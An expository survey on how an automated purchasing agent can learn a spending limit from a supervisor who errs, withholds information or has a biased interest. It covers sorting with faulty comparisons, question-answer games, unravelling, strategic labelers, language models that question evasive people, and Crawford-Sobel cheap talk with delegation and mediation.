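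Random mistakes can also persist when someone repeats a question. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, study how to sort a list when some comparisons of two items are wrong and repeating a comparison always gives the same result. No method can then guarantee a perfect order, but mistakes about different pairs are independent, so comparisons with other items can partly make up for a wrong one. If each comparison is wrong with a fixed probability below 1/4, their method very probably puts every item within a distance proportional to log n of its correct place, where n is the number of items. They prove that no method can guarantee a substantially smaller distance.

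This remedy can also fail when errors are motivated. Suppose the agent ranks 100 suppliers by asking the supervisor which of two is more reliable. The supervisor wants a friend's firm to come first, so they choose it in every comparison and answer honestly about the rest. The answers form a consistent ranking with the friend's firm at the top, even if it is the least reliable and belongs 99 places lower.

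Another common safeguard is to ask again, before each step, whether the target is still within the current range, and to go back if the answer is no. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) points out that such checks give confidence when errors are independent, but that correlated errors may be predictable from earlier ones, so the analysis has to cover the whole sequence. It proves a guarantee for correlated errors that depends on a bound on the probability of error sequences. The checks still don't catch a supervisor who always answers as if the limit were $500, because those answers are consistent with each other.

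An agent that suspects this can include it in its answer model. Suppose the supervisor is honest with probability 0.7 and otherwise answers every question as if the right limit were $100 higher. After the three answers that led a trusting agent to settle on $500 in the halving example, this agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to $500 and 0.3 to $400. More questions about the size of the limit won't help, because an honest supervisor whose right limit is $500 and a biased one whose right limit is $400 would answer them identically. To decide between the two, the agent needs outside evidence, such as old invoices, or a question that gives a biased supervisor a reason to answer differently.

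## Learning from a supervisor who tells the truth selectively

Some supervisors never lie to the agent, perhaps because the finance department can check their answers against the invoices, but they can still choose what to reveal. Suppose two of last year's 60 orders arrived late because the supervisor forgot to confirm them. When the agent asks about deliveries, the supervisor can truthfully say that 58 orders arrived on time without mentioning the two late ones, or decline to answer.

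### Games about who knows what

Ågotnes and colleagues study *question–answer games*, in which each player wants certain players to know, or not to know, certain things. A formula expresses each player's goal. In their main example, two spies, a and b, are after the same secret, which is whether p is true. Neither minds the other knowing the secret, as long as they know it too. The goal of spy a is

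(K_b p ∨ K_b ¬p) → (K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p)

which means that if b knows whether p is true, then so does a. Spy b has the same goal with a and b exchanged.

People can often get information only by giving some away, and Ågotnes and colleagues build this exchange into the rules of a game. Each player writes down one question, the players swap envelopes, and each must truthfully answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", so their only choice is what to ask. A player scores 1 if their goal is true after both answers and 0 otherwise.

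One of their examples fits the purchasing case. Suppose that the supervisor knows whether orders have grown (p), the agent has read the price list and knows whether prices have risen (q), and both know that at least one of these is true. The supervisor does not mind if the agent learns that orders have grown, provided that the supervisor then knows that prices have risen:

K_agent p → K_supervisor q

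If both claims are true and only the agent asks a question, the agent learns p, but the supervisor does not learn q and scores 0. If the supervisor asks about prices at the same time, the supervisor scores 1. A supervisor who asks about prices reaches the goal in two of the three possible worlds, while one who asks nothing may reach it in only one. Since the supervisor has to answer the agent, the supervisor's only protection is to ask a question in return.

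New information can make some goals false. For example, if spy b learns the secret and spy a does not, a's goal becomes false. A *positive* goal is one that new information cannot make false. Its formula can combine facts with "and", "or" and "knows", but it cannot require anyone not to know something.

If both players' goals are positive, the game has an equilibrium in every fully specified state, meaning one where the actual world is fixed. Each player can ask the question that would make the other reveal everything they know. If any narrower question would achieve the asker's goal, this one would too, because the extra information does no harm. The asker therefore can't do better with another question, whatever the other player asks. So when both players ask for everything, neither gains by changing their question.

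However, the players may not know which question that is. Suppose the supervisor has read either the price list or the delivery records, and the agent does not know which. A question about prices would reveal everything the supervisor knows in the first case, and a question about deliveries would do so in the second. Each case has an equilibrium, but the agent can't tell which one applies.

The proof also does not cover supervisors who want to hide something from the agent. A goal such as "the agent does not know why the orders were late" is not a positive goal, because one more answer could make it false.

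### When the speaker chooses what to say

*Dynamic-Epistemic Logic of Questions and Inquiry* (Minică, 2011) compares these games with *public announcement games*, in which each player chooses a true statement to make instead of a question to ask. If all goals are positive, a player can do no better than to state everything they know. Players always know what that statement is, whereas they may not know which question is best to ask, so they can find the equilibrium of an announcement game.

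A supervisor who wants to hide the forgotten confirmations would do better in an announcement game, where they can leave them out. In a question–answer game, the agent could force the supervisor to admit them, but only if it thought to ask about them.

Minică also describes "questioning games with oracles", which add a source that knows everything and has no interest in the outcome. The example has three facts, p, q and r. Player a knows whether q is true, player b knows whether p is true, and the oracle c knows about all three. Player a wants to know that p is true, and can ask b about p or c about r. Player b wants to know that q is true, and can ask a about q or c about r. The table shows each player's average score over the eight possible worlds for two of their strategies.

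| | b always asks a about q | b always asks c about r |
|---|---|---|
| a always asks b about p | a 0.5, b 0.5 | a 0.5, b 0 |
| a always asks c about r | a 0, b 0.5 | a 0, b 0 |

Neither player can average more than 0.5, because p and q are each false in half the worlds and nobody can know something false. In the only equilibrium, a and b always question each other. The oracle is better informed, but the questions a and b may ask it are irrelevant to their goals. A purchasing agent may face a similar choice between a supervisor who has a stake in the limit and a neutral accountant who can answer only questions about past invoices.

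Minică proves that when players have more complicated goals, some games of this kind have no equilibrium in which each player follows a fixed plan. In those games, a builder cannot use such an equilibrium to predict what the players will ask.

### What a question reveals about the asker

People usually ask about things they do not know, but for simplicity Ågotnes and colleagues also let players ask questions whose answers they already know. Minică points out that banning such questions would leave players with fewer strategies. In the example about orders and prices, they would have no choice, because the only alternative to the real question has an obvious answer.

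*How Can Questions Be Informative Before They Are Answered?* (2012) examines a class of inquiry games in which a yes-or-no question always reveals something about the asker's strategy but nothing about the state of the world. For example, an agent that asks whether the right limit is more than $450 and, after a "yes", whether it is more than $650 shows that it believed the "yes" and is halving the range. In the earlier case, by contrast, the supervisor learned from the agent's question that prices had risen, because that supervisor knew what the agent had already read.

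An agent's questions can reveal what it doesn't know, which helps a supervisor decide what to leave out. If the agent asks how many orders arrived late, it probably has not seen the delivery records, so it may not notice an omission. The supervisor can rely less on this inference if the agent sometimes asks questions it can already answer.

### Why silence can be bad news

The rules of a question–answer game force the supervisor to answer. Without such a rule, the agent can sometimes learn just as much by drawing the right conclusion from silence. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* showed this in 1981 for sellers who know the quality of their goods. Economists call the argument *unravelling*.

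Suppose the right limit is equally likely to be $200, $400, $600 or $800, and the supervisor has documents that prove which it is. The supervisor can show the documents or say nothing, but cannot forge them. For simplicity, suppose also that the supervisor wants the highest possible limit, whatever the right one is. If the agent sees no documents, it sets the limit to the average of the values for which it thinks the supervisor would stay silent.

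| Supervisor stays silent if the right limit is | Agent's limit after silence | Supervisor would gain by showing the documents if the right limit is |
|---|---|---|
| $200, $400, $600 or $800 | $500 | $600 or $800 |
| $200 or $400 | $300 | $400 |
| $200 | $200 | None of these |

If every supervisor stayed silent, the agent would set the limit at $500, and a supervisor who could prove that the right limit was $600 or $800 would do so. Silence would then mean $200 or $400, so the agent would set $300, and a supervisor who could prove $400 would do so. Only a supervisor whose right limit is $200 has no reason to show the documents, so the agent can take silence to mean $200. The agent therefore learns the right limit in every case, even though supervisors are not required to show the documents.

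The result is the same for the supervisor who wants a limit $100 above the right one. If the supervisor stays silent and several limits are possible, the agent sets their average, which is below the highest. A supervisor therefore prefers to prove the right limit when it is the highest of these. The agent can interpret partial evidence in the same way. If the supervisor's documents prove only that the right limit is at least $400, the agent should assume that it is exactly $400.

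### When silence remains ambiguous

Unravelling depends on several conditions, which a developer should check before building an agent that treats silence as bad news. The examples below again assume a supervisor who wants the highest possible limit.

The agent has to know that the supervisor has the evidence. Suppose that there is only a 1/2 chance of this, and that supervisors without documents cannot prove that they have none. If supervisors with documents stay silent when the right limit is $200 or $400, the agent's average after silence is

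(1/2 × $500 + 1/8 × $200 + 1/8 × $400) ÷ 3/4 ≈ $433

A supervisor who could prove $400 does better by staying silent, and one who could prove $600 does better by showing the documents. The unravelling therefore stops halfway. The agent sets too high a limit for some supervisors who are hiding documents and too low a limit for some who have none.

Evidence must also be easy to produce. The lowest limit the agent can infer from silence is $200, so proving that the right limit is $400 raises the agent's limit by at most $200. If that increase is not worth the trouble of finding the documents, the supervisor will not look for them, and silence could mean that the right limit is either $200 or $400.

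The agent has to know what the supervisor wants to hide. Suppose that half of all supervisors want a high limit and half want a low one, perhaps to restrain a rival department. The first group hides evidence for $200 and $400, and the second hides evidence for $600 and $800. The average after silence is then $500, and no silent supervisor gains by revealing the evidence.

Finally, the agent has to notice the supervisor's silence and be suspicious of it. An agent that always sets $500 when it sees no documents rewards supervisors for hiding low limits. A suspicious agent can still miss facts it never thought to ask about, such as the forgotten confirmations. The argument also requires claims that someone can verify, since otherwise every supervisor could claim the right limit was $800.

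### A labeler who earns money from each answer

The supervisors in these examples withhold answers to influence the agent's decision. In *The Human-AI Substitution Game*, Yan and Zhang (2024) study a human labeler who withholds answers to make the learning last longer. Companies that want to automate a job often need training data from the people who do it, and those people may lose the work once the program has learned it. Yan and Zhang mention the Hollywood screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on training AI with their scripts. They also cite research on masters who slow down their apprentices' training to keep cheap labour for longer.

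In this game, the learner has a finite set of examples and a list of hypotheses, each of which labels every example + or −. The labeler knows which hypothesis is right. The learner asks about one example at a time, and the labeler either gives the true label or abstains. The learner pays 1 for each label and nothing for an abstention, and it cannot ask about the same example twice. The game ends once the learner can identify the right hypothesis, and if that never happens, the labeler receives nothing.

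The learner wants to buy as few labels as possible, while the labeler wants to sell as many as possible. The labeler is not paid for abstaining, but abstaining can keep the learner from using an example that would have ended the game early.

### How an abstention can rule out hypotheses

Yan and Zhang illustrate the game with five hypotheses and three examples, which could be five rules for approving three orders.

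| Hypothesis | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | + | − | + |
| h₂ | − | − | + |
| h₃ | + | + | − |
| h₄ | − | + | − |
| h₅ | + | + | + |

Suppose the learner asks about x₁ and the labeler abstains. The ordinary version space still contains all five hypotheses, because the learner has received no label to rule any of them out. But h₁ and h₂ differ only on x₁, and the learner cannot ask about x₁ again. If either were right, the learner could never find out which, and the labeler would not be paid. The same is true of h₃ and h₄. A labeler who intends to be paid would therefore abstain on x₁ only if h₅ were right.

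The *effective version space* contains only the hypotheses that the learner could still identify:

E(V, S) = {h in V : every other hypothesis in V differs from h on at least one example outside S}

V is the ordinary version space, and S is the set of examples the learner has asked about. In the table, V contains all five hypotheses, S contains x₁, and E contains only h₅.

The labeler made a mistake by abstaining, because the learner identified h₅ without buying any labels. If the labeler had answered every question honestly, starting with x₁, the learner would have needed to buy all three labels. After the "+" on x₁, h₁, h₃ and h₅ remain. Only x₂ separates h₅ from h₁, and only x₃ separates h₅ from h₃.

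### Choosing questions when the labeler can abstain

If both sides play as well as possible, the number of labels the learner has to buy is

Cost(V, S) = min over x of max over y of [ payment for y + Cost after y ]

The learner chooses the example x that minimizes the total, and the labeler chooses the response y (+, − or abstention) that maximizes it. A label adds 1 to the total and an abstention adds 0. The cost is 0 when only one hypothesis remains in E. It is minus infinity when none remains, which keeps the labeler from making identification impossible. Yan and Zhang prove that, for any deterministic method that always finds the right hypothesis, some labeler can make the learner use at least Cost(H, ∅) labels, where H is the full list of hypotheses and ∅ means the learner has not asked anything yet.

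Calculating the best question exactly would mean looking ahead through every possible continuation. Yan and Zhang's *bisection algorithm* instead asks about the example that splits the effective version space most evenly. It then removes the hypotheses that contradict the label, or those that an abstention has made impossible to identify. The number of labels it buys is at most

G ln|H| + 1 ≤ Cost(H, ∅) × ln|H| + 1

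Here |H| is the number of hypotheses. G, the *global identification cost*, is the number of labels that would be enough in the worst case for a learner who knew all the labeler's responses in advance and only had to choose which to collect.

The logarithm comes from a result about single questions. If N hypotheses remain in the effective version space, there is always an example for which either label reduces N − 1 by at least a fraction 1/G. After k labels, N − 1 is therefore at most

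(|H| − 1) × (1 − 1/G)^k ≤ (|H| − 1) × e^(−k/G)

This falls below 1 by the time k reaches G ln|H|, and then at most one hypothesis is left. Abstentions cost nothing and never enlarge the effective version space. With 1,000 hypotheses and G = 5, the algorithm buys at most 35 labels.

### How much abstention can cost

Even a near-optimal algorithm can need many labels if the labeler can stall by abstaining. Yan and Zhang prove that abstention can raise the number of labels from roughly the logarithm of the number of examples to roughly the number of examples.

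The proof uses n hypotheses and two groups of examples. In the easy group, the labels change from − to + at a different point for each hypothesis, so the learner can find the point by binary search. In the hard group, each hypothesis labels a different example + and all the others −, so a "−" usually rules out only one hypothesis. The labeler abstains on the whole easy group and answers every question about the hard one. With 1,000 hypotheses, the learner needs about ten labels if the labeler answers everything, and up to 999 if the labeler abstains on the easy group.

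The labeler never lies and still lets the learner succeed in the end. In the purchasing example with eight limits, a consultant paid per answer could answer only questions about a single figure, such as "Is it $300?", and sell the agent up to seven answers instead of three. No algorithm can avoid this, because even a learner that chooses the best possible questions needs many answers. However, this is a worst case, which a labeler can achieve only if the questions they still answer are enough to identify the correct answer but are much less informative than the ones they decline.

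Combining questions can give the labeler another way to stall. Suppose an agent can ask about 20 past orders and needs one answer about prices and one about deliveries, and any of the orders could supply either. Asking separately would cost two payments. If the agent asks both questions at once and pays whenever the labeler answers at least one, the labeler can answer only the delivery question for the first 19 orders, answer both for the last one, and collect 20 payments. Yan and Zhang prove that combining tasks never costs more than the sum of their separate costs if the agent pays only for complete answers and the tasks are independent, meaning that any answer to one is compatible with any answer to the other.

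### If the labeler gets paid anyway

The learner can draw conclusions from abstentions only because the labeler loses everything if learning fails. Yan and Zhang argue that a contract could reasonably include this penalty. A labeler who knows the right hypothesis can always avoid it by answering honestly, and a client would be unlikely to hire a labeler who could not promise a result.

This fits a company that sells labels better than it fits an employee, who is paid whether or not the agent learns anything. An employee who fears being replaced may even prefer that the agent never learns. In the example with five hypotheses, suppose that h₁ is right and a salaried labeler declines to label x₁. The algorithm would select h₅ and stop. Its limit on the number of labels holds for any labeler, but it is certain to find the right hypothesis only if the labeler's responses make that possible.

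The agent can protect itself by also asking about x₂ and x₃. Only h₅ labels both of them +, so two "+" answers would confirm it. Any other combination would show that the labeler had not kept to the condition. This check requires up to two more labels, which is a small burden if acting on the wrong rule would have serious consequences.

In other cases, the effective version space becomes empty, and the algorithm stops because it can no longer identify any hypothesis, a check that ordinary halving lacks. Yan and Zhang construct a case in which an uncooperative labeler makes ordinary halving use a number of labels proportional to the number of examples, while their algorithm uses a number proportional to the logarithm of the number of examples. Before a critical question, the agent can also warn the labeler that abstaining would make success impossible. This helps with a labeler who stalls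 carelessly, but the warning would tell a labeler who wants the agent to fail exactly when to abstain.

Yan and Zhang forbid repeated questions in this game. Otherwise, a learner whose best question went unanswered would ask it again, the labeler would abstain again, and the game would never end.

### People who honestly do not know

A labeler may also abstain because they do not know the answer. An honest "I don't know" about x₁ is no evidence about whether h₁ or h₅ is right, but if the agent treats it as a strategic abstention, it can draw the same false conclusion as in the salaried labeler's case.

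Yan and Zhang compared their algorithm with ordinary halving and random questioning on small random problems, with 15 to 40 hypotheses, 5 to 30 examples, and labelers who abstained at random on up to 60% of questions. Their algorithm generally needed the fewest questions and random questioning the most, and the differences grew as labelers abstained more. When nobody abstained, their algorithm and ordinary halving performed identically, as they should. The advantage was largest with labelers who took no care to keep the right hypothesis identifiable. Part of that advantage came from stopping early when success was impossible, so it does not show that the algorithm learned more from those labelers.

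If the labeler knows only an approximately correct rule, the agent can aim for an approximate answer. It draws a random sample of examples and treats hypotheses as the same if they agree on every example in the sample. If the labeler's rule is wrong in at most 2% of cases, and the agent's rule differs from the labeler's in at most 2% of cases, the agent's rule is wrong in at most 4%.

An algorithm designed for labelers who are honestly uncertain can do badly with a strategic one. Huang and colleagues' method for people who have not yet made up their minds takes examples in the order they arrive. Yan and Zhang consider a learner that uses it to find a cutoff from m randomly ordered examples. If the labeler always answers, the learner obtains about log m labels on average, or roughly ten for 10,000 examples. A strategic labeler can label only the examples that slightly narrow the range of possible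 cutoffs. At least half the time, this can make the number of labels grow in proportion to √m, which is 100 for 10,000 examples.

A builder who does not know why a labeler abstains can look at which questions the labeler declines. An honest labeler tends to decline questions they find difficult, while one who is stalling declines those that would teach the agent most. If a labeler often declines informative questions but answers uninformative ones that are equally easy, the builder has some reason to suspect stalling.

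### Language models that look for withheld facts

These games give the answerer a short list of possible replies. In a conversation, people can also change the subject, answer a narrower question or mention only what makes them look good. *RPS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to question people who do this. The paper sorts what a user knows into facts that reflect well on the user, neutral facts, and facts that could harm the user. It assumes that users volunteer the favorable facts and reveal the harmful ones only when asked a suitable and sufficiently specific question.

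Before each question, their program chooses one of several prompts, which tell the language model what style of question to ask. Four styles come from guides to legal interviewing: open questions, precise questions about single facts, questions that cross-check details, and questions that point out gaps in the user's story. The program learns which style to choose from the reward

r = (distance before the answer − distance after it) ÷ distance before the answer

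The distance measures how far the program's information is from the full set of facts. The reward is the reduction in distance divided by the distance before the reduction, so going from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a reward of 0.25, and going from 0.2 to 0.1 gives 0.5. The division keeps the reward from disappearing late in the conversation, when there is less left to find out.

Wang and colleagues first tested the idea in a simulation with numbers instead of language. A program trained by reinforcement learning had to estimate the distribution of a simulated user's information from that user's answers. Its average error was about 0.01, whether or not the user favoured certain kinds of information. A program that asked random questions had an error above 3.

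The main test, IELegal, uses 1,000 criminal cases from Chinese court records, in an original version and one with added details. GPT-4o-mini extracted the facts of each case and sorted them by whether they helped or harmed the defendant. One language model played the defendant, with instructions that discouraged it from revealing harmful facts, and another played a lawyer who had to find out what happened. By the end of the conversation, RPS scored higher than every method with a fixed questioning style and than three methods that wrote or edited their own prompts. In the version with added details, RPS and the method that asked only open questions scored lower than the others at first but overtook them later.

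The score compares each statement the lawyer collected with the most similar true fact and averages the results, so it does not directly show how many harmful facts the lawyer uncovered. A lawyer who collected three harmless facts accurately could score higher than one who also uncovered a confession but in vaguer words. To find out whether the method overcomes concealment, one would need to count the harmful facts separately.

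The simulated defendants are also easier to predict than real ones. They hide facts because they are instructed to, without weighing the consequences of each admission. The program could learn which style of question gets them to reveal facts despite that instruction, but a real defendant might respond to a pointed question by saying nothing more.

In *YIELD*, De Lima and Yang (2026) collected 2,281 real conversations in which one side tries to obtain information from the other, with about 390,000 turns in total.

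| Kind of dialogue | Number |
|---|---|
| Oral history interviews | 1,383 |
| Judicial proceedings | 621 |
| Academic interviews | 148 |
| Journalistic interviews | 129 |

The dialogues average 171 turns, compared with 13 to 20 in three widely used collections of conversations about everyday tasks. The people answering have very different interests. Someone recalling their time in the Peace Corps may be glad to talk, while a lawyer before the US Supreme Court is trying to win a case. In one exchange, a lawyer concedes that some social media platforms have free-speech rights. Asked why those platforms are different, the lawyer replies that "there's a lot in there" and proposes to start with an earlier case.

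De Lima and Yang treat what the respondent knows as a hidden state that the questioner can observe only through the replies. One of their training methods scores each question by the value of the immediate reply plus the discounted value of later ones, so a question that brings out little at first can still score well if it leads to useful replies later. In pilot experiments, training on the dialogues made several language models question people more like the human interviewers did, and human evaluators confirmed this.

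Questioning that resembles a human interviewer's may still miss part of the truth, and the transcripts do not show what the respondents left out. IELegal's researchers know every fact, but its defendants are simulated. To measure how much a questioning method uncovers when people want to hide something, researchers could give human participants a set of facts and pay them for each harmful one they conceal.

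## Learning from a supervisor who can say anything at no cost

When nobody can check the supervisor's claim about the right limit, the agent has only that claim and what it knows about the supervisor's bias. It can no longer treat missing documents as bad news. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much the agent can still learn.

### Who knows what, and who decides

In their game, the supervisor learns the right limit, θ, and sends the agent a message, which can be anything at all. The agent, which does not know θ, then sets a limit y. In the standard version, every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the utilities are

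agent: −(y − θ)²

supervisor: −(y − θ − b)²

In the purchasing example, 1 stands for $1,000 and b is 0.1. Both sides know these formulas and the value of b. Because errors are squared, one error of $200 is as bad as four of $100, and the agent's best choice is the average of the right limits it still considers possible. The *loss* is the agent's squared error, averaged over all right limits. An agent that learns nothing sets a limit of $500 and has a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

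Neither side can make a binding promise. The supervisor, knowing the right limit, sends whatever message is best for them, and the agent then sets whatever limit looks best. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) contrasts this with *Bayesian persuasion*, where the speaker commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal.

### Why complete honesty fails

If the agent adopts every figure the supervisor reports, the supervisor has a reason to add $100. Subtracting $100 from each report does not solve this, because a supervisor who knows about the subtraction will add $200. The same problem arises with any code that lets the agent work out the exact limit, since the supervisor can send the message for a limit $100 higher.

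Wolitzky points out that the supervisor can still be honest if the possible limits are far apart. Suppose that only $100, $400, $700 and $1,000 are possible, and the right limit is $400 but the supervisor wants $500. Telling the truth leaves them $100 short, but claiming $700 would put them $200 over, so they tell the truth. The supervisor has no reason to lie whenever the gaps are at least 2b, or $200 here. In the version with eight limits, the gaps are only $100, so overstating by one step gives the supervisor exactly what they want.

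### How a question changes its meaning

With a continuous range of limits, the supervisor can still reveal something. Suppose the agent asks whether the right limit is more than $500, and sets $750 after a "yes" and $250 after a "no". The supervisor prefers $750 if they want more than $500, which they do whenever the right limit is above $400. A "yes" therefore means that the right limit is above $400.

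An agent that realises this will set $700 or $200 instead. These limits are lower, so the supervisor now says yes whenever the right limit is above $350. If both sides keep adjusting, the dividing line moves to $325, then to about $313, and settles at $300.

At that point, the agent sets $150 after a "no" and $650 after a "yes". A supervisor whose right limit is exactly $300 wants $400, which is $250 from each, so they don't mind which they get. Anyone with a higher right limit prefers to say yes, and anyone with a lower one prefers to say no. The agent could have asked "Is it more than $300?" from the start, and the supervisor would have answered truthfully.

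The same reasoning works for any number of intervals. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be three neighbouring boundaries. The agent sets the midpoint of the interval it hears about, and a supervisor at t₂ must find both midpoints equally good:

(t₂ + b) − (t₁ + t₂)/2 = (t₂ + t₃)/2 − (t₂ + b)

This simplifies to

t₃ − t₂ = (t₂ − t₁) + 4b

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b, which is $400 in the example. If the lowest interval has length L, N intervals cover the whole range when

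N × L + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

L must be positive, so N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With b = 0.1, this quantity is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so there can be at most two intervals. When there are two, their lengths are $300 and $700.

Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this interval form for a much wider range of utilities than squared errors. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

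*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models as biased advisers, gives exact boundaries for four of the biases in the table. The other rows and the losses follow from the formulas above.

| Bias | Boundaries between intervals | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $23, $86, $189, $331, $514, $737 | 0.003 |
| $40 | $10, $180, $510 | 0.013 |
| $80 | $13, $347 | 0.026 |
| $100 | $300 | 0.031 |
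| $120 | $260 | 0.035 |
| $250 or more | None | 0.083 |

Low claims are more precise than high ones because they go against the supervisor's interest. If the supervisor's bias is $250 or more, a single message carries no information.

### What the agent loses with only two messages

For the supervisor with a $100 bias, the loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. The typical error is therefore about $176, compared with $289 for an agent that learns nothing.

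Asking more questions in the same exchange does not help, because each set of answers leads to some limit, and the supervisor will give the set that leads to the limit they like best. In equilibrium, any two limits that the agent might set are more than 2b apart. Even if the agent used a questionnaire to ask for the right limit to the nearest $10, it would still set one of only two limits.

The vagueness also hurts the supervisor. Their average loss is always the agent's loss plus b², so it is about 0.041 here. If they could commit to reporting the exact figure, the agent would set the right limit every time and the supervisor's loss would fall to 0.01. But the agent would not believe such a promise, because the supervisor would want to break it as soon as they knew the right limit.

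The game also has a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the supervisor's messages mean nothing and the agent ignores them. Wolitzky describes an argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel against expecting this outcome. A supervisor whose right limit is $0 wants a limit of $100. Under babbling they get $500, so they would rather admit the truth and get $0. The argument assumes that the agent would believe this admission, which Wolitzky considers natural when the speaker has an upward bias. In the two-message equilibrium, the same supervisor gets $150, which is closer to $100 than $0 is, so they have no reason to admit the truth.

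### Why believing the supervisor can work better

An agent that believes every answer ends up with whatever limit the supervisor wants. The supervisor reports the right limit plus $100, up to a maximum of $1,000. The loss is about 0.009, less than a third of the sceptical agent's loss. Without the maximum, the loss would be exactly b², or 0.01.

The trusting agent does better because its limit follows every change in the organisation's needs, even though that limit is nearly always $100 too high. The sceptical agent's limit is right on average but can be wrong by as much as $350.

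Believing every answer has the same result as letting the supervisor set the limit, which economists call *delegation*. In 2002 Wouter Dessein compared delegation with communication in Crawford and Sobel's model. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* summarises his conclusion that delegation is better whenever the expert's messages could be informative at all. The formulas show why for squared errors. The loss from delegation is b², while the loss from communication is b² + 1/48 with two intervals and at least 8b²/3 with three or more.

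This kind of trust is not an equilibrium of the original game, because an agent that understands the bias would rather subtract $100 from each report, and the supervisor and the agent would end up with two messages again. The builder therefore has to program the agent to adopt the reported figure, and the supervisor has to know that neither the agent nor anyone else will adjust it afterwards. The supervisor may be easier to convince when the agent is a program rather than a manager, since the organisation can show the supervisor the rule.

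The organisation can do better still by letting the supervisor choose any limit up to a cap of 1 − b, which is $900 here. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, prove that for biases up to $500, no rule does better, even one that involves chance.

With this cap, the agent sets $900 whenever the right limit is above $800. The average of those right limits is $900, so it is the best single figure for them. The cap lowers the loss only slightly, from 0.0093 to 0.0087, and a cap that is too low can raise it. With a cap of $800, the loss is 0.010.

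| Bias | Best single-message equilibrium | Agent believes every answer | Agent believes answers up to the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.031 | 0.0093 | 0.0087 (cap $900) |
| $200 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.029 (cap $800) |
| $300 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.054 (cap $700) |
| $400 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.075 (cap $600) |

### When trust fails

Trusting the supervisor without a cap is worse than ignoring them when the bias exceeds about $326. A cap extends the range of biases over which listening to the supervisor helps, but once the bias reaches $500, the best rule is to set $500 whatever the supervisor says.

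An unknown bias is more dangerous than a moderate known one. If three-quarters of supervisors had the usual $100 bias and the rest wanted the highest limit they could get, whatever the right one was, an agent that believed them all would have an average loss of 0.090, more than if it ignored them all. The $900 cap would reduce this to 0.067. If some supervisors wanted limits that were too low, the agent would also need a minimum.

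Delegation also assumes that the supervisor already knows the right limit. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), experts choose what to find out, and those who make the decision themselves learn only what they need to serve their own interests. If they have to persuade someone else, they know that the listener will discount such one-sided knowledge, so in some cases they also look into what matters to the listener. Communication then works better than delegation. A supervisor who can set the limit alone might count how many special approvals it would save them but never check how much money past orders wasted.

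*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes another exception, in which a junior official advises a minister through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official filters the advice in a way that makes the junior willing to reveal more. For some degrees of disagreement, this arrangement serves the minister better than delegating.

If the agent cannot commit to a rule, a long working relationship may partly replace the commitment, because each side can stop cooperating if the other takes advantage. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study an expert and a decision-maker who face a series of new decisions. In theory, the threat of ending cooperation can give the decision-maker their best possible result. But carrying out the threat may hurt both sides, so after a breach they would be tempted to agree to start afresh. If both expect this, the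 threat no longer deters a breach.

Kivinen and Kuzmics find that the efficient arrangements that survive this problem are compromises. In one kind, the expert tells the truth and the decision-maker does not fully exploit it. For example, the supervisor might always report the right limit and the agent might always add $50. The agent's loss would then be 0.0025, and the limit would be only $50 from the one the supervisor wants. Whether this bargain would last depends on how much both sides care about future decisions.

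### Why a follow-up question can backfire

An agent that keeps control of the decision might try to learn more by asking further questions. After hearing that the right limit is more than $300, the agent could ask whether the limit is more than $450, then set it at $375 if the answer is no or $725 if the answer is yes. The supervisor would also answer this question honestly if it were taken alone.

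However, the follow-up would give the supervisor a reason to answer the previous question falsely. Suppose the right limit is $290 and the supervisor wants $390. Truthfully answering "not more than $300" gets them $150. If they expect a follow-up, they can say "more than $300", then "not more than $450", and get $375, only $15 less than they want.

Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, found a way around this. The follow-up question has to depend on chance, so that a supervisor who exaggerates runs a risk. Wolitzky works through their method for a bias of exactly 0.1:

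1. The agent asks whether the right limit is more than $200. After a "no", it sets $100.
2. After a "yes", a random draw decides whether the conversation continues. With probability 4/9, it ends and the agent sets $600.
3. With probability 5/9, the agent asks whether the right limit is more than $400, and sets $700 or $300.

A supervisor whose right limit is $200 wants $300. An honest "no" gets them $100, for a squared error of 0.04 with amounts in thousands of dollars. A "yes" gets them $300 with probability 5/9 and $600 with probability 4/9, for an average squared error of 4/9 × 0.09, which is also 0.04. A supervisor with a lower right limit would find $600 even worse, so they honestly answer "no".

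If the agent made the draw alone, it could always claim that the result allowed another question, and the supervisor would no longer fear ending up with $600. The two sides can instead use a *jointly controlled lottery*. Each names a number from 0 to 8 at the same moment, and they divide the sum by nine. The conversation continues if the remainder is 4 or less. As long as one side picks at random, the other cannot influence the result.

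The three steps reduce the loss by less than 3%, from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Goltsman and colleagues prove that no conversation can do better at this bias. Even with a neutral mediator, the loss cannot fall below b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.03. Two rounds of talk are enough to reach this minimum if the bias is at most $125.

More talk can help when the bias is larger. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) showed that, in a general class of games, long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even if only one side has information to give. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to Crawford and Sobel's model. It studied conversations in which the supervisor has two possible messages each round, one of which ends the talk. For biases between $125 and about $354, each added round improves the best such conversation. That conversation can also be informative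 for biases between $250 and about $354, where a single message would reveal nothing.

A mediator can reach the 0.03 minimum with one message by occasionally passing on the wrong recommendation. Goltsman and colleagues give a formula for this method, which Blume, Board and Kawamura had proposed earlier. With a bias of $100, it works out as follows:

| Supervisor's report to the mediator | Usual recommendation |
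|---|---|
| Less than $40 | $100 |
| $40 to $320 | $180 |
| More than $320 | $660 |

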